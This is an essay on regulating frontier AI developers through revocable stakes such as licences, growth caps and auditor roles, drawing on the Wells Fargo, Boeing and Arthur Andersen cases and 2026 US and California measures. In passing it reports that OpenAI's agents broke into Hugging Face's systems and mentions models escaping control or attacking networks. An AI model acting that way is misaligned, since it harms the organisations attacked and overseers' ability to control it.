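On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo, then the third-largest American bank by assets, not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Employees trying to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank could keep its customers, and it could make new loans if it let other assets shrink. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called the punishment "unprecedented".

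The bank had to make its board more effective, improve its programs for managing compliance and operational risk, and have an outside party review the work before the Federal Reserve would lift the cap (Wells Fargo, 2025). It also agreed to replace four directors within the year, according to a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

The cap cost Wells Fargo's shareholders far more than the $185 million that regulators had fined the bank over the accounts in 2016. On the first trading day after the announcement, the bank's shares fell about 9%, while the American market fell about 4%. The bank was worth roughly $310 billion, so the extra five points came to about $16 billion.

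Investors probably expected the cap to end soon, so the eventual cost may have been higher. Bank of America's assets grew by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. At that rate, Wells Fargo would have finished 2024 with roughly $840 billion more in assets than it did. If the gap had grown steadily and the extra assets had earned 1% a year, the lost profit would total about $29 billion. That estimate is on the high side, because a bank with Wells Fargo's problems might have grown slowly even without the cap, and growth would have required more shareholder capital.

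The bank first hoped to be free of the cap within about a year, but it took more than seven because the Federal Reserve insisted on seeing the reforms work. The cap stayed in place through a change of chief executive, while other agencies kept finding new failures. The congressional letter lists several, including advice to investment clients that led to a $35 million fine. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after two outside reviews. It wrote at the time that the repair work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

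Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credited management, board oversight and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The bank had a strong reason to hurry because it was losing billions of dollars, but its reforms still took seven years. This suggests that a large company can't always reform quickly, however much it stands to gain.

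It is less clear that the cap deterred misconduct at other banks. In 2024 a regulator imposed a similar cap on the American business of TD Bank, a Canadian company that had pleaded guilty to letting criminals launder money. TD's failures had continued for more than five years after the Wells Fargo order. Other banks may have become more careful, but nobody has shown that they did.

The closest equivalent for an AI developer would be a limit on computing power. Like the refusal of new chips discussed earlier, it would let the developer keep serving its customers but cost it more the longer it lasted. The main difficulty would be how quickly AI changes. A cap of the same length imposed on OpenAI in late 2019, when its best language model was GPT-2, would still be in force. An AI regulator would need conditions that a developer could meet in weeks, such as running a particular test, so it would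 have to accept smaller reforms.

A regulator can also soften a penalty when the public needs the firm. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve loosened its cap on Wells Fargo's assets so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses. A government that had restricted an AI developer might face similar pressure if it wanted the developer's help against a cyberattack.

### The limit on Boeing's output

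On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Everyone survived. Investigators found that factory workers had removed the panel to repair rivets, that somebody had put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded the work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. On January 24 it also barred Boeing from increasing production of the 737 MAX, which limited output to 38 aircraft a month. The agency sent more inspectors into the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan to fix its quality problems. Boeing promised more training, closer inspection of the fuselages it bought from a supplier, and less work done out of sequence. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of progress, including hours spent redoing work and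 shortages of parts.

The limit barely affected output for more than a year, because Boeing slowed its own production to deal with defects and a strike stopped the line for almost two months in late 2024. Boeing reached 38 aircraft a month only around the middle of 2025. In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 after reviewing the production line, and Boeing planned further increases in steps of five.

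It is hard to say how much the FAA's limit on Boeing's production achieved, because inspectors, airlines and Boeing's new management all wanted fewer defects, and Boeing might have made the same changes without it. The limit did stop Boeing from raising production before it had shown that it could build aircraft properly. Four extra aircraft a month, at roughly $50 million each, would bring in about $2.4 billion a year, so Boeing had good reason to meet the FAA's conditions.

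An earlier and harsher penalty had not prevented the lapse. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA grounded the model for 20 months, which cost Boeing around $20 billion. The company knew what another loss of permission could cost, but no executive decided to leave out four bolts. A threat to a company's owners works best on choices that managers make knowingly, such as skipping a safety test to finish first. It does less to prevent mistakes they don't know about, such as an engineer giving a test model more internet access than anyone intended.

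The FAA also has an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because every new aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness before delivery. After the crashes, the agency stopped letting Boeing issue those certificates itself for the 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again on alternate weeks. An AI regulator could check each new model before release, but one approved model can run in millions of copies.

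Foreign competition might also matter more for AI than for aircraft. Few airlines could switch from Boeing to its main rival, Europe's Airbus, because Airbus had sold its comparable aircraft years ahead. An AI developer's customers could move to another company's model the same day, perhaps to a Chinese one that anyone can download. The same kind of restriction would therefore hurt an AI developer more than it hurt Boeing and inconvenience its customers less, but it would help rivals sooner.

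### How Arthur Andersen lost everything

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees and $9.3 billion in annual revenue. It audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In autumn 2001, as federal investigators began asking questions, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. In March 2002, prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstructing justice, and a jury convicted it in June.

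The court fined Andersen $500,000. But the Securities and Exchange Commission does not normally accept audits from a convicted firm, and Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. Many clients had already left, because an auditor's signature is useful only if investors trust it. In each of these cases, the monetary penalty was small compared with the firm's other losses.

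| Firm | Fine linked to the misconduct | Cost of the lost or restricted permission |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | $185 million in 2016, and $3 billion in a later settlement | About $16 billion of market value on the first trading day |
| Boeing | $3.1 million, proposed by the FAA in 2025 | Up to $2.4 billion a year in sales for every four aircraft a month |
| Arthur Andersen | $500,000 | A business with $9.3 billion in annual revenue |

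The last column lists different kinds of costs, and Andersen's includes the loss of clients who would have left even without a conviction. Still, the table supports the earlier suggestion that governments will restrict a company's business in ways that cost it far more than any fine they would impose.

Andersen's partners stood to lose almost everything, but the threat did not deter them. Enron had paid the firm $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of its revenue. A single owner would never have risked the business for one client. But the partners who worked on Enron's account depended on it personally, while all the firm's partners shared the loss. AI developers could have the same problem if a team leader earned a promotion by releasing a model on time while the whole company bore the risk to its license.

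In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict even if they thought Andersen's staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully. The ruling did not establish that the firm was innocent, and the government chose not to try it again. By then only about 200 employees remained, mainly to deal with lawsuits. Most of Andersen's 28,000 US employees had had nothing to do with Enron. Many found jobs at the other large firms, but the partners lost much of the money they had invested.

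When Arthur Andersen collapsed, about 2,300 public companies had to find a new auditor, most of them within months, and they had four large firms to choose from instead of five. Closing a frontier developer would probably disrupt its customers less, because switching models is faster than switching auditors. But the closure would be just as hard to reverse. The developer's researchers would join competitors within weeks, and if a court restored its license three years later, it would have obsolete models and no staff.

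### Whether prosecutors now avoid closing large firms

Critics say that Andersen's collapse taught prosecutors to spare large companies. Prosecutors have since relied heavily on deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file charges but promise to drop them if the company pays, reforms and stays out of trouble for a few years. They also use non-prosecution agreements, in which they file no charges. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, counted 255 of these agreements between 2001 and 2012.

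Some officials have admitted worrying about the wider damage a conviction could do. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG acknowledged selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors accepted a $456 million deferred prosecution agreement. A conviction might have left only three large auditors. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted serious failures to stop money laundering and paid $1.9 billion under a similar agreement. A money-laundering conviction would have forced a regulator to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. A congressional report later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled a recommendation to prosecute because they feared for the financial system. HSBC seems to have avoided the penalty because it was so severe.

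The number of agreements alone is weaker evidence, because agreements give prosecutors money and promises of reform without the risk of a trial, which would be attractive even if no company had ever collapsed. Gabriel Markoff, a lawyer, studied convictions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2010 and found none that failed because of its conviction. Prosecutors may have exaggerated the danger, or they may have convicted only companies they expected to survive.

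American authorities will convict a large firm, but they try to make sure that the conviction doesn't close it. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and TD Bank did in 2024. All three kept their American banking licenses. New York's regulator instead barred BNP Paribas from handling certain dollar payments for a year, and TD had to limit its growth.

The agreements also don't reliably prevent further offenses. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. The agreements may still have had some effect, because a company with 200,000 employees will probably commit some offense again whatever it promises.

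Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021 over the two 737 MAX crashes. Two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance program. Boeing disputed this but then agreed to plead guilty, and a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement and the judge dismissed the case. The United States has no other maker of large airliners, and a conviction could also have put Boeing's military contracts at risk.

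A leading AI developer would have good reason to expect similar treatment. In the earlier example, a regulator caught 30% of skipped tests and revocation cost the owners $600 billion. If the government revoked a large developer's license after only one in twenty proven breaches, the expected loss from skipping a test would fall from $180 billion to $9 billion. If it instead limited the developer's growth after four in five proven breaches, at a cost to the owners of $60 billion, the expected loss would be $14.4 billion, so the smaller penalty would deter more.

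## Who could hold such a stake and be believed

A developer will ignore a threat that it doesn't expect anyone to carry out. Regulators and prosecutors have often spared large firms the worst penalties available, and the firms know it. So who holds the stake matters as much as its size. In 2026 the leading American developers made a set of safety promises, but no one held a stake that a developer would lose for breaking them.

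### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page, voluntary document with four layers of oversight. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results.

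The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. She runs a company that sells such audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

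On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that nothing yet gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. On December 3, its members met the companies and set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Reuters' account, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions no penalty for missing a date.

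A company that broke the accord would lose some goodwill. If it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might also sue it for deceiving consumers. But a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably lose little beyond that goodwill. The companies will presumably keep the promises that cost little, such as forming a committee, but no stake backs the expensive promise to fix whatever the auditor finds, even if that delays a launch.

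### Five tests for a holder

A holder needs five things to make a developer's promise believable:

1. Power to take the stake away, either in law or by physically controlling it.
2. A way to detect that the developer has broken its promise.
3. Willingness to act when the time comes.
4. Nothing to gain from acting without cause.
5. Permanence, so that its power and policy survive elections and changes of ownership.

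Willingness is the hardest to judge in advance, because it depends on a calculation that the holder will make only after the breach. Let D be the harm that acting would prevent, as far as the holder cares about it, and R the value to the holder of being believed next time. Let C be the cost of acting to the holder itself, and K the cost to the people it answers to, such as voters or shareholders. The holder acts only if

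D + R > C + K.

Suppose a regulator learns that a developer has released a model without a promised test. As before, skipping the test creates a 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $50 billion. If the regulator counts only the harm to its own country, and that is a quarter of the total, D is $12.5 billion. Suspending sales until the developer runs the test might cost customers $1 billion, so the regulator will do it.

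Running the test late costs the developer little, though, so having to do so is a weak deterrent. The regulator needs to add a penalty, but once the developer has run the test, a penalty prevents no further harm from this breach. D is then zero, and the regulator gains only R, the benefit to its reputation. Suppose R is $15 billion, because other developers will keep more of their promises if they see this one punished. If revoking the license would cost customers and the country $150 billion, the regulator won't do it. The developer can work this out before it skips the test, so the $600 billion its owners would lose from revocation doesn't deter them.

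D would be larger if the breach suggested that the developer would skip other tests. The developer also can't be sure how the regulator will weigh these things, so the threat of revocation still deters it somewhat.

R, the holder's gain from being believed, depends on how long the holder expects to stay in the role. A regulator that will deal with the same few developers for twenty years gains a lot, while a minister who expects to leave in six months gains almost nothing, like a company making its last sale.

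### Presidents, agencies and courts

A president can act faster than any other holder, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed, and can draw on intelligence agencies to detect some dangers. But a president might also have aims other than preventing harm. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that the administration's informal power over AI is worse than a licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration would be. An agency would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas the government acted against Anthropic on verbal evidence and relented after private talks.

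Londoño writes for the Cato Institute and dislikes both arrangements. He predicts that companies that refuse the "voluntary" tests will face retaliation, but one case is weak evidence for that. Still, the risk of retaliation could be enough to make a developer start pleasing officials instead of keeping its promises.

Officials may also have private interests. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation does not prove that they did, but conflicts of interest matter more when one official can suspend a trillion-dollar company's best product.

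Presidents also leave office. The Atlantic Council piece on the June suspension observes that a government can undo executive measures as easily as it makes them. A developer that expected to finish a dangerous system in 2030 would care little about the policy of a president whose term ends in January 2029.

An independent agency, run by commissioners with fixed terms, should last longer and owe fewer favors. That independence is fragile in the United States. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for cause.

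An agency would also need the staff to detect breaches. The closest thing the federal government has is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under agreements with developers. In July the Atlantic Council piece described it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that government testing could still be faster and more independent than building a private market for it, because there are only about five frontier developers to test. However, there is no accepted way to measure some of the risks, such as a developer losing control of a system.

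The developers disagree about how much power such an agency should have. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan notes that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. CAISI would therefore have no stake it could take away. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Two days after that, the government suspended Anthropic's own models without any such procedure.

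Courts are the strongest candidates on motives and permanence. Federal judges serve for life, have no customers to lose and gain nothing by closing a company. They can also jail people who defy them. But a court needs a law or contract to enforce. A developer could give it something to enforce by agreeing to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge supervises for years. Because courts can't go looking for breaches, someone else would still have to discover one and bring it to court, and the developer might release two more models before the judge ruled. Courts therefore seem more useful as a check on a faster holder than as the holder.

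### California's private verifiers

Private verifiers can have skilled staff inside the developer, which governments lack. California's governor signed two laws about these verifiers on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. The agency must write criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation. The grounds to consider for either step include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may charge the developer it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

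The law has little effect on developers. According to its text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no one has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a past audit under the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers something to lose. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that private bodies could have certified models and later decertified them. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. A developer that lost the certificate would have lost this protection. The certificate would therefore have worked as a stake partly by weakening the threat of damages under ordinary liability. The legislature dropped both the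 certification and the presumption.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the same agency before they sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. Under the conditions listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work, assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the same area at the developer during the previous twelve months, or let staff seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred staff from taking such a job for a year afterward. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these conditions.

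An auditor must also report whether the developer has followed its own safety protocols, where these fall within the audit's scope. This is close to the information a holder would need, but the law requires the auditor to report it to the developer, not to the state. California has created a stake only for auditors, whom it can remove from the registry for violating the law, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

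A verifier paid by the companies it checks might lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them if it has only five possible clients. Free help can create dependence too. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, used about $400,000 of computing credits donated by OpenAI to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the attackers. A less scrupulous verifier might hesitate to offend a company whose tools it needed for the next investigation, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

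The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would license verifiers nationally, would give them a strong reason to report bad news. A verifier that had verified an unsafe model would lose its license unless it could show that it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer then ignored. Verifiers might respond by listing every flaw they can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

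### Suppliers and foreign governments

Chip and cloud suppliers can physically cut a developer off, but they mostly can't see whether it has run a safety test. The rent they collect from developers and the shares they hold in them also give them reasons to ignore violations. They are less independent of the government than they seem. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, and on November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues recount that the board had reinstated him by November 23, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. A board that yields to such pressure over its own chief executive might also yield over whether to cut off a customer.

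The European Commission doesn't depend on American developers for a military lead, and no single election can repeal the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. But it can take away only the European market, and a developer might rather leave Europe for a while than lose a race at home. European customers would suffer too. Washington can also retaliate. Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. And a Commission that wanted to help European AI companies would have a reason to bring a weak case against an American one.

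A group of states could control more of the chip supply than any one member, and a treaty would outlast most governments. No such group exists for AI. Members would have to agree on what counts as a breach and let inspectors into data centers, and the country with the leading developer would have the most to lose by joining. That country could also join and later leave, as the United States has twice done with the Paris climate agreement.

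| Possible holder | Power | Detection | Willingness | Nothing to gain without cause | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President or minister | Strong, though courts may object | Fair | Depends on politics | Poor | Poor |
| Independent agency | Strong if a law grants it | Fair, with enough staff | Fair | Fair, with some risk of capture | Fair |
| Courts | Strong once somebody sues | Poor | Good for clear breaches | Good | Good |
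| Licensed private verifiers | None of their own | Good, with full access | Poor if the developer pays | Fair | Poor if the developer can replace them |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Strong over rented computers | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| European Commission | European market only | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Group of states | Strong in theory | Fair, with inspectors | Poor | Fair | Fair |

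These ratings are judgments, and a well-written law could improve several of them. No candidate does well on every test, so the best holder may be a combination, such as a verifier that detects a breach, an agency that acts on it and a court that can stop the agency.

### Developers too important to punish

A holder may fail to act because too many people depend on the developer. Hospitals and banks that have built their software around a model would complain within hours of a suspension. Generals who used the model to plan operations might object too. If foreign rivals were a few months behind, officials would also worry about giving up the national lead. These pressures all raise K and grow with the developer's success. A government is then least willing to stop the most capable developer, which may also be the most dangerous.

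A developer can encourage this on purpose. Selling a model to federal agencies for a dollar looks generous, but it also makes the model harder to remove later. The company doesn't need to bribe or lobby anyone if it becomes difficult to replace before the government discovers a breach.

Revocation is the hardest penalty to threaten credibly because it harms the most people. But even a modest penalty can seem too harmful to enforce during a crisis, as it did with Wells Fargo in the pandemic, so a developer might benefit from timing its breach to coincide with one.

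### Hostages that tempt their holder

The opposite failure is a holder that uses its power for other ends. The best stake is therefore one that is worth a great deal to the giver but little to the holder. In his 1983 article on credible commitments, Oliver Williamson illustrated the danger with a king who must hand over one of two daughters as a hostage. He loves them equally, but others consider only one beautiful. He should send the other, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

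Cash is therefore a poor stake, because a government that seizes a $100 billion bond has $100 billion to spend. A license looks much safer, because revoking it destroys most of its value and leaves officials with nothing to sell.

But the holder can profit just by threatening to take the stake, as long as the developer has something the holder wants. In the running example, the owners and managers together would lose $700 billion from revocation, so they would accept almost any demand that cost them less. The government might demand shares in the company, or a change in what the model tells users about an election.

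Governments have used permissions this way. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the United States 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. The Commerce Department could sell these licenses even though they are worthless to the department itself. The Pentagon used the same kind of pressure when it demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

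The costs that discourage a holder from punishing a breach also discourage it from penalizing a developer without cause. Revoking an innocent developer's license would still cost $150 billion, and the developer might defy the threat because it doubts the holder would carry it out. This makes it difficult to prevent both unpunished breaches and unjustified penalties. Any remedy that makes a penalty easier to impose after a breach also makes it easier to impose on an innocent developer, unless the remedy separately raises the cost of unjustified action.

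### Starting with small restrictions

A holder is more likely to impose a penalty if it can start with a small one. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes such a system as a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom and license revocation at the top. The regulator moves up only if the company doesn't cooperate, so it rarely has to use the most destructive penalties.

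The right first step sometimes costs the owners more than another option would. The table combines earlier estimates of the owners' losses with invented costs to everyone else, in billions of dollars. The regulator has already made the developer run the missing test, so it weighs each further penalty against a reputation worth $15 billion.

| Further penalty | Loss to owners | Cost to the regulator and the public | Would the regulator impose it? |
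|---|---|---|---|
| One-month halt in training | 75 | 10 | Yes |
| 45-day suspension of all services | 8 | 30 | No |
| Revocation | 600 | 150 | No |

Halting training costs the public less than suspending services, because customers can keep using the models they already have. On these figures, the regulator should threaten a halt rather than revocation, which would deter no breaches if nobody believed the threat. With a 30% chance of detection, the threat of a halt would deter breaches worth up to $22.5 billion to the developer.

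Small restrictions reduce the risk that the holder won't act. But they increase the risk of abuse, because an official can impose a month's delay on a critic without angering many voters. They also give a developer less reason to avoid a first breach, which is dangerous if that breach could cause the catastrophe. A law could let the regulator skip the smaller restrictions when the breach was deliberate.

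### Penalties that start by themselves

Another approach is to take the decision away from whoever holds the stake. A license could lapse every three months unless an auditor certified that the developer had run the required tests. Officials who wanted to spare the developer would have to issue a waiver and defend it in public, whereas now they can spare it by doing nothing.

The European Union has tried something similar with its limits on government deficits. In November 2003, finance ministers declined to move toward fining France and Germany, which had both broken the limit. The EU changed the procedure in 2011 so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. In 2016, however, the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had broken the rules. The automatic step still depended on the Commission's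 proposal, so officials' reluctance to fine governments shifted to that earlier decision.

An automatic penalty for an AI developer would have to leave as little as possible to judgment. "The auditor has not filed a certificate by March 31" would work as a trigger, but "the model poses an unacceptable risk" would not, because someone would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. A drawback of the certificate trigger is that the developer might satisfy the auditor on paper while neglecting dangers that the certificate doesn't cover.

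The default matters most when the government is slow. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could release their models if an understaffed CAISI missed its deadlines. If they had to wait for a decision, CAISI could not let a model through by neglect, but a hostile official could block a company by doing nothing. One compromise would be to make the release wait, but allow a court to order CAISI to decide within a few days once the deadline had passed.

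Automatic penalties reduce both favoritism and reluctance to punish, since officials can't choose who is penalized. They handle honest mistakes less well. If an auditor went bankrupt in the last week of March, a developer could lose its license through no fault of its own, so the rule would need a short grace period.

### Dividing the power between two holders

A law could also require two holders to agree before a developer is punished. Suppose that each would punish 80% of breaches and 10% of innocent developers, like the governments in the earlier example of chip licenses. If they decide independently, they would agree to punish 64% of breaches and 1% of innocent developers, so the gap between the two rates would fall from 70 points to 63. This change would sacrifice little safety and give the developer much more protection from wrongful punishment.

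The arithmetic doesn't hold if the two holders answer to the same person. The Atlantic Council piece proposes that CAISI review models for safety, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restrict a model only if CAISI has made a written finding against it. This would separate technical judgment from enforcement, but both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so a determined secretary could pressure both. A finding from a body outside the department would protect developers better.

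Requiring two holders to agree reduces abuse but makes inaction more likely, because a developer needs to win over only one of them to block action, and each can blame the other for doing nothing. Reaching agreement also takes time, which a government may not have if a model is already attacking computer networks. The law could let an agency suspend a model on its own authority for up to 30 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The agency could still do some damage in a month, but it would find it harder to extract concessions by threatening a permanent ban.

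### Published criteria and fast courts

Published criteria help separate justified penalties from unjustified ones. The Atlantic Council piece lists what they should contain: the capabilities that trigger a review, what distinguishes a flaw the developer can patch from a national emergency, the notice a developer gets, and how it can appeal. It concedes that a statute can't stop a later administration from acting differently. Courts would still have a standard for judging that administration's actions.

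Suppose, as in the earlier guess about Anthropic, that a developer faces a 50% chance of suspension if it breaks a commitment and a 10% chance if it keeps them all. If a court quickly overturned 80% of the baseless suspensions and mistakenly overturned 10% of the justified ones, these chances would fall to 45% and 2%, and the gap between them would widen from 40 points to 43. The court has to be quick because a developer that wins after a year has already lost its customers.

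Good criteria are hard to write for the dangers that matter most. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal never defines "severe risk", although several of its provisions depend on the term. She adds that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and that four years later the government still hadn't settled how to define the incidents they must report. Criteria about broken promises would be easier to write, since a judge can tell whether a developer ran a test it had promised to run.

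Requiring officials to prove their case in court mainly reduces abuse. It can also make them more hesitant to act, because they will avoid doubtful cases and some evidence will be secret. Judges may not be much of a check in such cases, as the appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon against Anthropic suggests.

### Keeping services running under another operator

If the government could keep essential services running without a developer, it would have less reason to spare that developer. Britain has done this with railways. In 2021 the government found that Southeastern, a private train company, had failed to declare more than £25 million it owed taxpayers. A state-owned company took over that October and kept the trains running. Ministers would have found it much harder to remove Southeastern if doing so had stopped the trains.

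An AI developer's replacement would need the model's weights, the software that runs it and enough computers. Cloud companies already host some developers' models for their own customers, so one of them could take over service to hospitals and other essential users. The developer would have to agree in advance to license the model for, say, six months, and the replacement would have to practice the changeover. The replacement could run existing models that had passed their tests but would not train new ones. In the earlier table, such a plan might cut the public cost of a 45-day suspension from $30 billion to $5 billion, and the regulator would then be willing to impose the suspension.

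The plan does not help if the danger comes from the model the hospitals use. It also creates another copy of the weights that someone could steal, and an operator that knows the system less well may run it less safely.

A continuity plan also makes the stake more attractive to its holder, because a government that can revoke a license and keep the service running gets a working business rather than one that has stopped operating. In Britain, the state-owned company has since taken over other rail lines as their contracts ended, under a policy of public ownership that didn't depend on any misconduct. The takeovers were lawful and many voters wanted them, but they show that a government with an operator ready can take over a service without any breach by the company running it.

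If the developer gets the revenue while the replacement is in charge, the penalty loses most of its force. If the treasury gets it, officials have a reason to invent a breach. If customers get it as lower prices, they may support the suspension even if there was no breach. The replacement could instead keep only enough to cover its costs and a fixed fee, and pay the rest into an account that a court controls. The court would return the money to the developer if it found no breach, and otherwise use it to compensate people whom AI systems had harmed.
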